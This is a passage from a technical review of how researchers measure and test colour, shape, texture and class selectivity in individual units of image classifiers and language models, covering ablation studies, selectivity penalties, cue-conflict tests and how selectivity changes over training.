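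Cammarata now describes the cat-and-car unit as a V-shape unit, because a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the unit still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

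If this is right, object labels made a shape unit look like a mixture of unrelated things. The same may be true of other units. Cammarata counts more than a hundred units in InceptionV1 that respond to a particular pose, whether the object is a car or a dog. Showing the cat-and-car unit drawings of Vs in many colours, and cat faces with their points rounded off, would test its new description. If the rounded faces still excite the unit, the V explains only part of its response.

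Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The objection is serious because an observer can usually find something that almost any two things have in common. One remedy is to check whether a description predicts the unit's response to new inputs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, did this for another language model. Given only a description of a neuron, a second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one dominant function, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

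In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study of language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

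An image unit could work the same way. If a unit responds to both red and round things, but later layers use it only as evidence for "tomato", it has two roles by its selectivity scores but one by its effect. The scores cannot detect that single role because they measure only what excites a unit.

### What to report for each unit

Even if every unit had one main role, many would not fit into either "colour" or "shape". A unit that detects ladybirds has a single role, but it may respond only when both the red colour and the round outline are present. Cammarata's 90% could therefore hold in a network where few units depend on colour alone or shape alone. Reporting each unit's colour share, shape share and the interaction between them is better than picking one label.

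In a small design, the size of the interaction alone can be misleading. If the images are red and green circles and squares, a unit might respond with 10 to anything red and to any circle, and with 0 to the green square. Colour, shape and their interaction each account for a third of its variance, just as they do for a unit that responds only to red circles. The two units differ in the sign of the interaction, because the first responds less to a red circle than the sum of the separate effects of colour and shape, and the second responds more. With 12 colours and 50 shapes, the shares of variance are enough to tell the units apart. They are 80% colour, 18% shape and 2% interaction for the unit that responds to either property, while interaction accounts for 90% for the unit that responds only to red circles.

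If a unit's activations can be negative, its positive and negative values need separate scores. Suppose a filter's sums are 6 for a red circle, 6 for a red square, 0 for a green circle and −6 for a green square. Scored together, they give 82% colour, 9% shape and 9% interaction, so the filter looks like an ordinary colour unit. Scored separately, the positive values give 100% colour, but the negative response occurs only for green squares.

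In most convolutional networks, this matters only for scores taken before the network sets negative sums to zero, because later layers never receive the negative values. In other networks, it can affect the output. Tigges and colleagues found that the neurons in their language model have most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd.

Their results also bear on how many weak activations a score should include. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which seems to support scores based on the strongest responses. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in 23 language models and found that some need far more active neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share that had to stay active ranged from 21.5% in the largest model to 37.9%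 in the smallest. A small image network may also need its moderate activations, so a colour or shape score should include them.

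## Tests that remove selective units or remove the cue from the image

A unit can respond strongly to red even if the network never uses that response to name an object. To find out whether the response matters, researchers can remove the unit from the network, or remove a cue such as colour from the image, and see what the network then gets wrong.

### Setting a unit to zero

In an *ablation* test, the researcher sets a unit's output to zero for every image, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and measures the accuracy again. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, also tried fixing each unit at its average output, which reduced accuracy more than setting it to zero. A likely reason is that many units output zero for most images, so later layers were trained mostly with zeros from those units.

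The main weakness of ablation is that other units may carry the same information as the removed ones. Suppose a network answers "tomato" when the outputs of two red units add up to more than 4, and each unit outputs 5 for a tomato. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 5, so the answer stays the same. You have to remove both to see that the network depends on red. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this redundancy in practice, with several units representing the same feature. Some training methods may encourage it. For example, dropout switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying information into several units.

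A small loss after removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit's information is unimportant.

### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more to a network's performance than other units. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They scored every unit with the class-conditional mean index, removed units one at a time, and compared each unit's score with the resulting increase in the network's error.

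The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Part of this negative correlation may come from pooling the layers, because selectivity rises with depth while ablation does the most damage in early layers. In a layer-by-layer analysis, the later layers showed no relationship, and most of the negative correlation came from the early ones. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing selective units improved classification.

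Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, that "cat neurons" are no more important than units with confusing responses. But the index they used counts a unit as selective only if it prefers one class. A unit that responds to anything red is easy to interpret, yet it could score as low as a confusing one. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their result may not extend to it.

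Redundancy could also explain some of the result. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units in 2018, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed several units together.

### Losses in single classes

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms.

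An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, and these two classes account for 38 of them. Some classes became slightly more accurate, so the average slightly understates the losses in the others. For more than half of the units in the bed unit's layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

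The loss in the worst-hit class is a biased measure, because one of 365 classes will do badly by chance. Suppose removing a unit switches 5% of answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. With 200 test images per class, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 5 percentage points. In ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 images each, it would lose about 10. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions, each a mixture of many units, which are subject to the same bias. Single units still caused larger losses in particular classes.

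Removing a more class-selective unit tended to reduce accuracy more in the class it affected most, but less overall, so the two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from a unit's Network Dissection scores which class its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right for 39% of units in networks it had not seen, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units.

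Removing small groups of units produces much clearer effects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these four, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and without the top 20 it fell to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units left in the layer, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts.

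Bau and colleagues chose these units for the damage their removal causes, so the experiment does not show that selectivity would have identified them. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, come closer to testing whether it would. They sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how much more a unit responds to one class than to others and how active it is on average. They then removed one group at a time and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers. In AlexNet, removing the most selective and most active group from the third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. Removing equally selective but less active groups generally had much less effect. The pattern was less clear in ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, where removing other groups also had an effect.

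The index used by Morcos and colleagues is a ratio, so a unit that outputs 10 for one class and 0 for the rest scores 1, and so does a unit that outputs 0.01 and 0. The second unit usually has little influence on the next layer, which may help explain the weak correlations they found. The colour index based on grey copies is also a ratio, so it has the same problem, and a colour score is more informative when reported with the unit's average activation.

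Hayne and colleagues also found groups of units from which a simple classifier could identify a class well, but whose removal did not affect the network's recognition of that class. These units respond more to other classes, so the classifier can identify the class from their low activity, which the network does not seem to use.

### Training with a penalty on selectivity

Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the quantity that training minimises:

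loss = classification error − α · (mean class selectivity)

The selectivity term averages the class index over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and an α of 0 gives ordinary training. Each setting had 20 networks, trained from different random seeds.

For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. Setting α to −1, which penalises selectivity, lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity with a positive α reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at +5 accuracy fell to about 25%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity about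 20-fold lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

The penalty could have moved class information from single units to mixtures of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixtures with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. So in most layers, the penalty did not simply shift selectivity from single units to mixtures.

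The experiment is good evidence that a network can classify images well without highly class-selective units. But the penalty produces a different network, so the experiment does not rule out that an ordinary network relies on its selective units.

It also provides little evidence about colour. Suppose half of the images in every class are red. A unit that responds equally to all red images and to nothing else has the same mean activation for every class, so its class selectivity is 0 and the penalty does not affect it. To test colour, a researcher would have to replace the class means in the index with means for each colour.

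### Keeping only the shape or texture units

Islam and colleagues ran the closest test for shape. They ranked the units in the last stage of ResNet-50 by the paired-image score, once for shape and once for texture. They kept only the top units from one ranking, set the rest to zero, and trained a small *read-out* network on the outputs of the units they kept. One task was to mark which pixels belong to an object, and a separate task was to name the class of each pixel.

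The read-out worked better with the top texture units than with the top shape units in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, and the reverse was true in the network trained on stylised ImageNet. This is expected if the scores identify units that matter, because texture does not indicate which object a stylised image shows.

A second test gave mixed results. Islam and colleagues trained the read-out on all 2,048 units, then removed the top 300 from a ranking without retraining. The table shows how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, as mean intersection over union in per cent. "Residual" units are those the method assigns to neither shape nor texture.

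| Units removed | ImageNet: outline | ImageNet: class | Stylised: outline | Stylised: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 50.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| 300 shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| 300 texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 300 residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

For naming the class, the pattern matches the first test, but the effects of removing shape and texture units differ by only 0.4 and 2.1 points. The pattern is reversed for outlines, where removing shape units did more damage in the ImageNet network and removing texture units did more in the stylised one. Some of these differences may be noise. In the stylised network, for example, the outline score was slightly lower after removing 200 shape units (57.3) than after removing 300.

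Islam and colleagues conclude that the stylised network relies more on its shape units, partly because its class score fell further as they removed more of those units. But the starting scores in the table match their other results for a one-layer read-out on the ImageNet network and a three-layer read-out on the stylised one. If the table used those read-outs, the two networks differ in their read-outs as well as their training, and only comparisons within one network are safe.

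The ranking may also mix up shape and texture units. It uses mutual information, which depends on the square of the correlation, so a negative correlation ranks as high as a positive one of the same size. A pure texture unit, whose expected shape correlation is −0.25 here, would therefore rank above a unit that does respond weakly to shape, with a correlation of 0.2.

Both tests also measure how well the read-out can use the units. They don't use the network's own classifier, which labels the image.

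### Images with conflicting cues

Removing or changing a cue in the image tests the network's own classifications. The best-known example is the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues, which gives one object the texture of another. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the test has 1,280 images in 16 categories, made from 160 pictures for shape and 48 for texture. It measures *shape bias*, n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of classifications that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Islam and colleagues report a shape bias of 22.1% for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 81.0% for the same architecture trained on stylised images.

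Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in these images covers the background as well as the object, which gives the network more information about texture than about shape. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this by masking the background. The shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its size. The network itself had not changed, so shape bias measured this way depends on the size of the texture and is not a fixed property of the network.

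In another test, which included colour, Wolff and Wolff trained ResNet-18 to classify images that each contained a pair of features, chosen from three shapes, three textures and four colours. They then showed the networks new pairs whose features belonged to different classes. The networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the preferences reversed, and no kind of feature had an advantage of its own. Simple features on a black background differ greatly from photographs, but the result is hard to reconcile with an inherent preference for texture.

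Another weakness of the shape bias is that it ignores answers that match neither cue. Kim and colleagues note that a network with 8% correct shape answers and 2% correct texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they allowed all 1,000 ImageNet answers, convolutional networks named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, which gives a shape bias of about 16%. When they restricted the answers to a preselected set of classes, the figures were 20% and 30%, which gives a shape bias of about 40%.

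Kim and colleagues made separate images of pure shape and pure texture, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct class. ResNet-50's texture preference score was 0.49, which indicates almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The two cues came from different classes, such as hourglasses for shape and brain coral for texture, so the balance may depend partly on the choice of classes.

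### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed cues from images instead of putting cues in conflict. They used smoothing, grey copies and the six-by-six shuffle, which disrupts local shape. They also used a coarser three-by-three shuffle, which mainly disrupts global shape. Twenty people classified the same images after seeing each for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

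| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |

With better training, ResNet-50 keeps more than twice as much of its performance when local shape is suppressed, so its dependence on local shape is not built into the architecture. Suppressing local shape reduced performance more than suppressing texture did in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions include zebras, corn and stone walls, which can often be identified from a small patch.

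By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their methods, however, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. This difference must explain some of the gap between 80 and 28. Shuffling also adds lines between the tiles. When the researchers drew the lines of an eight-by-eight grid over intact photographs, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy, compared with 7% when they shuffled the tiles. The lines may therefore account for up to half of the loss at that grid size, though they also interrupt some outlines.

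Cue suppression has the same weakness as ablation, because the remaining cues may carry the same information. A grey tomato is still round, so a network that normally uses colour can often use shape instead. To check for this, Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once in networks fine-tuned on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and almost entirely lost with only colour. Colour alone is therefore rarely enough for these networks, although it can still help them distinguish objects of similar shape.

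The experiments with masked backgrounds, pure cues and suppression all give evidence against an inherent texture bias. The original result still describes how networks respond to the cue-conflict images it was based on.

### What a colour score says about a decision

Ablation could show which units are responsible for a network's dependence on colour, but no published study appears to have removed the colour-selective units from an image classifier. A network may have many colour-selective units that hardly affect its output, so counting them cannot establish that colour is important for object recognition. Rafegas and colleagues base their argument for colour's importance on the large number of such units.

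The closest evidence is about orientation. Leavitt and Morcos report that Ukita (2018) removed units from convolutional networks and found that highly orientation-selective units mattered more for accuracy than less selective ones. Colour, like orientation, is a simple property of the image, so colour units may well behave more like orientation-selective units than like class-selective ones, but this is an untested guess.

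A good test would combine both kinds of removal. The researcher would remove all the strongly colour-selective units in a layer together, to limit the problem of redundancy, and measure accuracy on both colour photographs and grey copies. Suppose the intact network scores 70% in colour and 50% in grey. If removing the colour units lowers these scores to 55% and 49%, the units carry colour information that the network uses. If the scores fall to 55% and 35%, the units also do something else, such as detecting edges. Removing the same number of equally active units with low colour scores would show how much accuracy to expect to lose from any removal of that size.

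On its own, a high colour score is evidence that a unit's output follows colour in the images tested, but not that the network called something a tomato because it was red. The score makes the unit a reasonable candidate for ablation, especially if the unit is also highly active. A low score does not rule a unit out, because the network can combine several weakly selective units into a strong signal for colour.

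## How the number of selective units changes during training

Most studies of selectivity during training score a whole layer at several checkpoints and report a total or an average. These figures can stay constant while individual units change roles. If a layer of 256 units has 40 colour units at epoch 10 and 40 at epoch 90, they may be the same units or entirely different ones. If the total rises from 40 to 60, at least 20 units have changed roles, but as many as 100 could have, if all 40 original colour units lost the role and 60 others gained it.

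### Shape and texture over 90 epochs

Islam and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on stylised ImageNet, saving 18 checkpoints of each, evenly spaced between epochs 0 and 90. They estimated the shape and texture shares of a layer from pairs of images that match in either shape or texture, but not both. Early in training, the last stage responded mainly to texture. Its shape share then grew and its texture share fell, both faster in the network trained on stylised images. In the second-to-last stage, which they tracked only for ImageNet, the shape share barely rose.

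The shape share grows only slightly in the ImageNet network. The formula Islam and colleagues used would still give a shape share of about 12.5% to a layer whose units respond only to texture, and the last stage of a fully trained ResNet-50 has 17.0%. The rise can therefore hardly exceed 4.5 percentage points, or about 92 of the 2,048 units. With stylised images the final share is 26.2%, so the rise could be about three times as large.

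Some of the smaller rise may come from a falling texture correlation, which raises the shape share even when the shape correlation doesn't change. If the average texture correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.62 during training and the shape correlation stayed at −0.06, the shape share would rise from 16.0% to 17.1%.

Islam and colleagues also trained a small read-out network for each checkpoint to mark the objects in photographs, using only the checkpoint's frozen last stage. At the 10-epoch checkpoint, the overlap with the true outlines was 77.1%, which is 97.1% of the final score of 79.4%. When the read-out also had to name the class of each pixel, it scored 52.9% at 10 epochs, which is 88.2% of the final 60.0%. The remaining improvement in naming came when the researchers later reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

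The network seems to learn outlines and labelled regions at about the same time. The first 10 epochs account for 89% of the improvement over an untrained network for outlines and 87% for labelled regions. These percentages suggest that outlines are learned well before labels because they include what an untrained network can already do. An untrained ResNet-50 scores 58.0% for outlines and only 6.0% for labelled regions, with what appears to be the same kind of read-out.

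### Colour before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen found that colour, shape and texture could be decoded even from untrained networks. They also trained networks to name one of these properties while the other two varied independently of the label. After training, the required property was easier to decode, unless its decoding accuracy had already been 100%. The other two were generally harder to decode, though their decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

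A property can also become harder to decode during training even when it would help with the task. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, shape became harder to decode when colour predicted the label equally well. When shape and texture predicted the label equally well, texture became harder to decode from AlexNet's last convolutional layer than it was before training. In each case the network kept the property that was easier to decode before training.

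Hermann and Lampinen also varied how closely a second property was linked to the one that determined the label. Training suppressed the second property about equally whether the link was weak or fairly strong. The second property became slightly easier to decode than before training only when the two matched in 90% of the images. In photographs, colour and object are linked, but usually less closely than that.

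Decoding does not show how many of a layer's units respond to colour. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) counted these units in 300 small networks trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. Each network had two layers modelled on the retina, followed by up to four modelled on the visual cortex. The second retinal layer was a bottleneck of 1 to 32 units.

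They showed each network plain colours at 360 hues and compared each unit's output with its baseline, the output for a black image. A unit is *colour-opponent* if some hues raise its output above the baseline and others lower it below. A unit whose output changes with hue but never crosses the baseline is non-opponent, although it may still prefer a particular hue.

Before training, none of the networks had any colour-opponent units. After training, almost every unit in the narrowest bottlenecks was colour-opponent, while up to half of the units in wider ones were non-opponent. In the layer after a narrow bottleneck, many units responded to specific hues without being opponent. Harris and colleagues conclude that the networks learn all their opponency during training.

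The test itself may partly explain why the count starts at zero. These networks replace negative sums with zero, and Harris and colleagues seem to classify units by their outputs after this step. If the constant that each filter adds to its sum starts at zero, as it often does, every unit in an untrained network outputs 0 for a black image. No hue can lower that output, so no unit can count as opponent, whatever its weights.

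For example, a filter that adds the red value and subtracts the green value outputs 1 for pure red, 0 for black and 0 for pure green. If training raises its constant to 0.5, the outputs become 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The unit is now colour-opponent, although its weights for red and green have not changed.

Comparisons between trained networks avoid this problem and support the view that colour-opponent units develop when colour is useful. Harris and colleagues trained some networks on images whose red, green and blue channels were randomly shuffled, so that colours were no longer consistent from one image to the next. Most of the colour opponency disappeared, but opponency for striped patterns remained. Networks trained to read house numbers, for which colour matters little, also had fewer colour-opponent units than those trained on CIFAR-10.

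The hues that units prefer also change with training. In untrained networks, the preferred hues were those where each colour channel is either fully on or fully off: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. This is a side effect of random weights. If a unit's response increases with the amount of red, it is highest when red is at its maximum. After training, more units preferred green or magenta and fewer preferred the other four. Some units in the bottleneck responded most to hues between these six, such as orange-red and a blue close to cyan.

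The intermediate hues seem to come from the training images. When Harris and colleagues rotated every hue in the images by 90 degrees, the peak at orange-red moved by exactly 90 degrees, to green. The more common peaks moved only to the nearest extreme colours. This suggests that most units separate the colour channels in whatever way is convenient, while a minority adapt to colours common in the training images.

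The order in which a network receives its training images can have a lasting effect on how many colour units it has. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, trained an AlexNet on blurred grey images for 100 epochs and then on sharp colour images for another 100, to imitate how an infant's eyesight develops. Its first-layer filters ended up less sensitive to colour than those of a network trained on sharp colour images for all 200 epochs, so the later colour training apparently did not undo the effect of starting without colour. The difference in sensitivity appeared in all five training runs.

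Vogelsang and colleagues also removed colour-sensitive units from these image classifiers, but only from the first layer. In the network first trained on grey images, removing the least colour-sensitive filters reduced accuracy much more than removing the most colour-sensitive ones. Removing fewer than a quarter of the least colour-sensitive filters also eliminated the network's preference for shape over texture in images with conflicting cues. Both differences were smaller in the ordinarily trained network. A network can therefore rely heavily on its colour-insensitive units, and the images it receives early in training affect how much it does.

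### A burst of class selectivity in the first epoch

The most detailed curves track selectivity for object class. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet and computed every unit's class-conditional mean index after each of the 90 epochs. They averaged the index within each of the network's four modules (successive groups of layers).

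Average selectivity jumped in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three modules, it then fell quickly over the next three to five epochs and changed slowly after that. In the last module, it stayed high. Ranadive and colleagues had expected selectivity to rise quickly and then level off, as accuracy does, but only the last module followed that pattern.

Part of the jump may come from the index, which depends on how often a unit responds. The validation set has 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. A unit that responds at random to half of all images would typically score about 0.18, because one class will by chance contain unusually many of those images. A unit that responds at random to 1% of images would score about 0.78. If units responded to fewer images as the first epoch progressed, the average index would rise even if they carried no more information about class.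 The effect is probably smaller in practice because the index uses a unit's average over a whole activation map, which is rarely exactly zero.

Ablation gives independent evidence that the class-selective units present early in training matter. Ranadive and colleagues removed units one after another, starting with the most selective, and rescaled the accuracy so that results from different epochs were comparable. In the first and third modules, this reduced accuracy more in early epochs than in later ones. The trend was less clear in the second module. Removing units in random order reduced accuracy by about the same amount at every epoch, so the early networks were not simply more sensitive to losing units.

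The most class-selective units in these three modules became less important over time, but even in the early epochs, removing them did less damage than removing random units. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage throughout training than removing random ones.

To find out whether the network needs the early burst, Ranadive and colleagues applied the selectivity penalty of Leavitt and Morcos to the first three modules, at a strength of 20. Applying it from epoch 0 lowered accuracy throughout training, on both training images and new ones. When they applied it from epoch 5, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. Starting at epoch 1 was also nearly harmless, so the sensitive period seems to be the first epoch. When they switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

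Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early selectivity serves as a shortcut. They found that the first and last modules represent images similarly at the start of training, and they take this as a sign that the network is close to linear. Later layers could then pass on the rough class information that early layers provide, until the network learns something better.

The experiment is good evidence that a strong penalty in the first epoch is harmful, but weaker evidence that the loss of selectivity causes the harm. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9. With a penalty strength of 20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, so at first the penalty may influence the weights about as much as the task does. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help either, and Ranadive and colleagues conclude that both more and less selectivity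 than usual is harmful. The same results would be expected if any large extra term in the loss disturbed the beginning of training. A penalty with a strength of 1 made little difference, regardless of when it began.

### Object detectors and the starting count

*Network Dissection* reports a smoother change. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, or 3% of the standard 300,000-step run. By then the network had processed about 2.6 million images, at 256 per step.

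*GAN Dissection* (2018) found that the number of object units also rises during training in a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. As training continued, the units matched more object classes and matched them more closely. But this network produces only low-resolution pictures early in training, so part of the increase may reflect sharper pictures.

Whether a network has any selective units before training depends on the criterion for selectivity. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in networks with random weights. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, an untrained ResNet-50 had units that seemed selective for faces or scenes, but the selectivity did not hold for new images. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category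 selectivity* used a very strict statistical threshold and a second set of images, and found category-selective units only in trained networks.

Testing units on a second set of images is therefore especially important for measuring how much training has added to the final count of selective units, whether those units are selective for colour, shape or objects.

### Orientation in a vision transformer

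The most recent study of this kind concerns another architecture and a simpler property. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer onwards, whereas a convolutional unit initially receives only a small neighbourhood. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, followed the units of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions, across its public checkpoints. They used striped patterns at 36 orientations and scored each unit with an *orientation selectivity index*:

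OSI = | Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ) | / Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the unit's response to stripes at angle θ, minus its smallest response. Each orientation contributes an arrow of length r(θ) pointing at angle 2θ. The angle is doubled because stripes at 0 and 180 degrees are identical. The index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths, so a unit that responds to only one orientation scores 1.

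Mohan and colleagues shuffled the orientation labels many times and counted a unit as selective if its score with shuffled labels reached its real score in fewer than 5% of the shuffles.

Training increased the number of orientation-selective units in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep layers. The early layers reached their final state very soon after training began, while the deep layers lost selectivity gradually over many epochs.

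The comparison with the untrained network is essential because the test is lenient. The test subtracts the smallest response, so a unit whose output varies between 100 and 101 can score as high as one whose output varies between 0 and 1. Stripes 5 degrees apart also look almost the same, so even a unit with random weights will respond similarly to neighbouring orientations. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so even a weakly tuned unit can pass easily.

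In the trained transformers that Mohan and colleagues examined, the deep layers still contained information about orientation. A simple linear model could recover the angle of the stripes almost perfectly from every layer, including those where orientation no longer had much influence on how similarly the network represented different images.

### Comparing the time courses

| Property | Network | Measure | Moments scored | Change during training |
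|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture (Islam and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | image pairs | 18 over 90 epochs | shape share rises and texture share falls in the last stage |
| Colour (Hermann and Lampinen) | AlexNet, ResNet-50 | decoding | before and after | perfect at first in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, usually weaker if the task needs another property |
| Colour (Harris and colleagues) | small networks | opponent units | before and after | from none to half or more of the bottleneck |
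| Object class (Ranadive and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | mean index | every epoch | early jump, then a fall except in the last module |
| Orientation (Mohan and colleagues) | transformer | selectivity index | public checkpoints | rises in early and middle layers, falls in deep ones |

Untrained networks have perfect colour information by one measure and no colour-opponent units by the other. These results are compatible because a classifier can decode colour from a layer that has no such units.

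The timing of the measurements may also explain why only class selectivity has an early peak. Ranadive and colleagues scored the network after every epoch, while Islam and colleagues used checkpoints about five epochs apart. A peak like the one for class selectivity would be largely over by the second of those checkpoints, so the number of shape units might also jump and fall in the first few epochs without appearing in the published curve. The colour data cover only two points in training, so the number of colour units could have changed in any way between them.

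The opposite trends for class and orientation in the deep layers are more likely to reflect a difference between the two properties. The last layers of a classifier have to separate the classes, whereas the exact angle of a stripe is of little use for matching photographs with captions. Still, the two studies used different architectures, training tasks and indices, so comparing both properties within one network would be more convincing.

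Epoch numbers are also a poor basis for comparing studies. Harris and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, or about a million small images, which is fewer than ResNet-50 processes in its first epoch on ImageNet. A network that has finished training in one study may therefore have had less training than a network at the first checkpoint in another. Comparing networks by the number of images processed is fairer, though small networks and easy tasks will still need fewer images.

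One experiment followed two competing features during training, using rows of binary digits instead of images. In the *Supplementary Material for "What shapes feature representations?"*, Hermann and Lampinen describe a network that could use either an easy feature, which predicted the label 65% of the time, or a difficult one, which predicted it 90% of the time. Before training, only the easy feature was decodable above chance, with an accuracy of about 75%. Its decodability and the network's use of it rose sharply, then declined as the network learned the difficult feature.

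If colour is easier to learn from photographs than shape, a network should rely on colour most in the early epochs and shift towards shape later. Islam and colleagues' curves fit this prediction, because the texture share, which also includes responses to colour, falls while the shape share rises. A direct test would score colour and shape separately on the same units, at several checkpoints within the first epoch.

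## Whether the same unit keeps its role from checkpoint to checkpoint

Within one training run, a unit is easy to follow because it keeps its position in the network. The fortieth filter of a layer at epoch 90 is the same filter as at epoch 10, with its weights updated by training. A researcher can therefore score every unit at each saved checkpoint and see whether the colour units at epoch 10 are still colour units at epoch 90.

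No published study appears to follow both colour and shape scores in the same convolutional units over training. Ranadive et al., Harris et al. and Mohan et al. all report figures for many units together.

Such summaries can hide changes in individual units. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines language models whose neurons form groups called experts. Between neighbouring checkpoints of the main training run, the importance of individual neurons changed noticeably more than the importance of whole experts.

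### A table of who stayed and who switched

Suppose a layer has 200 units, and 60 of them score as colour-selective at epoch 10. At epoch 90 there are again 60, and 36 of these are the same units.

| | Colour at epoch 90 | Not colour at epoch 90 | Total |
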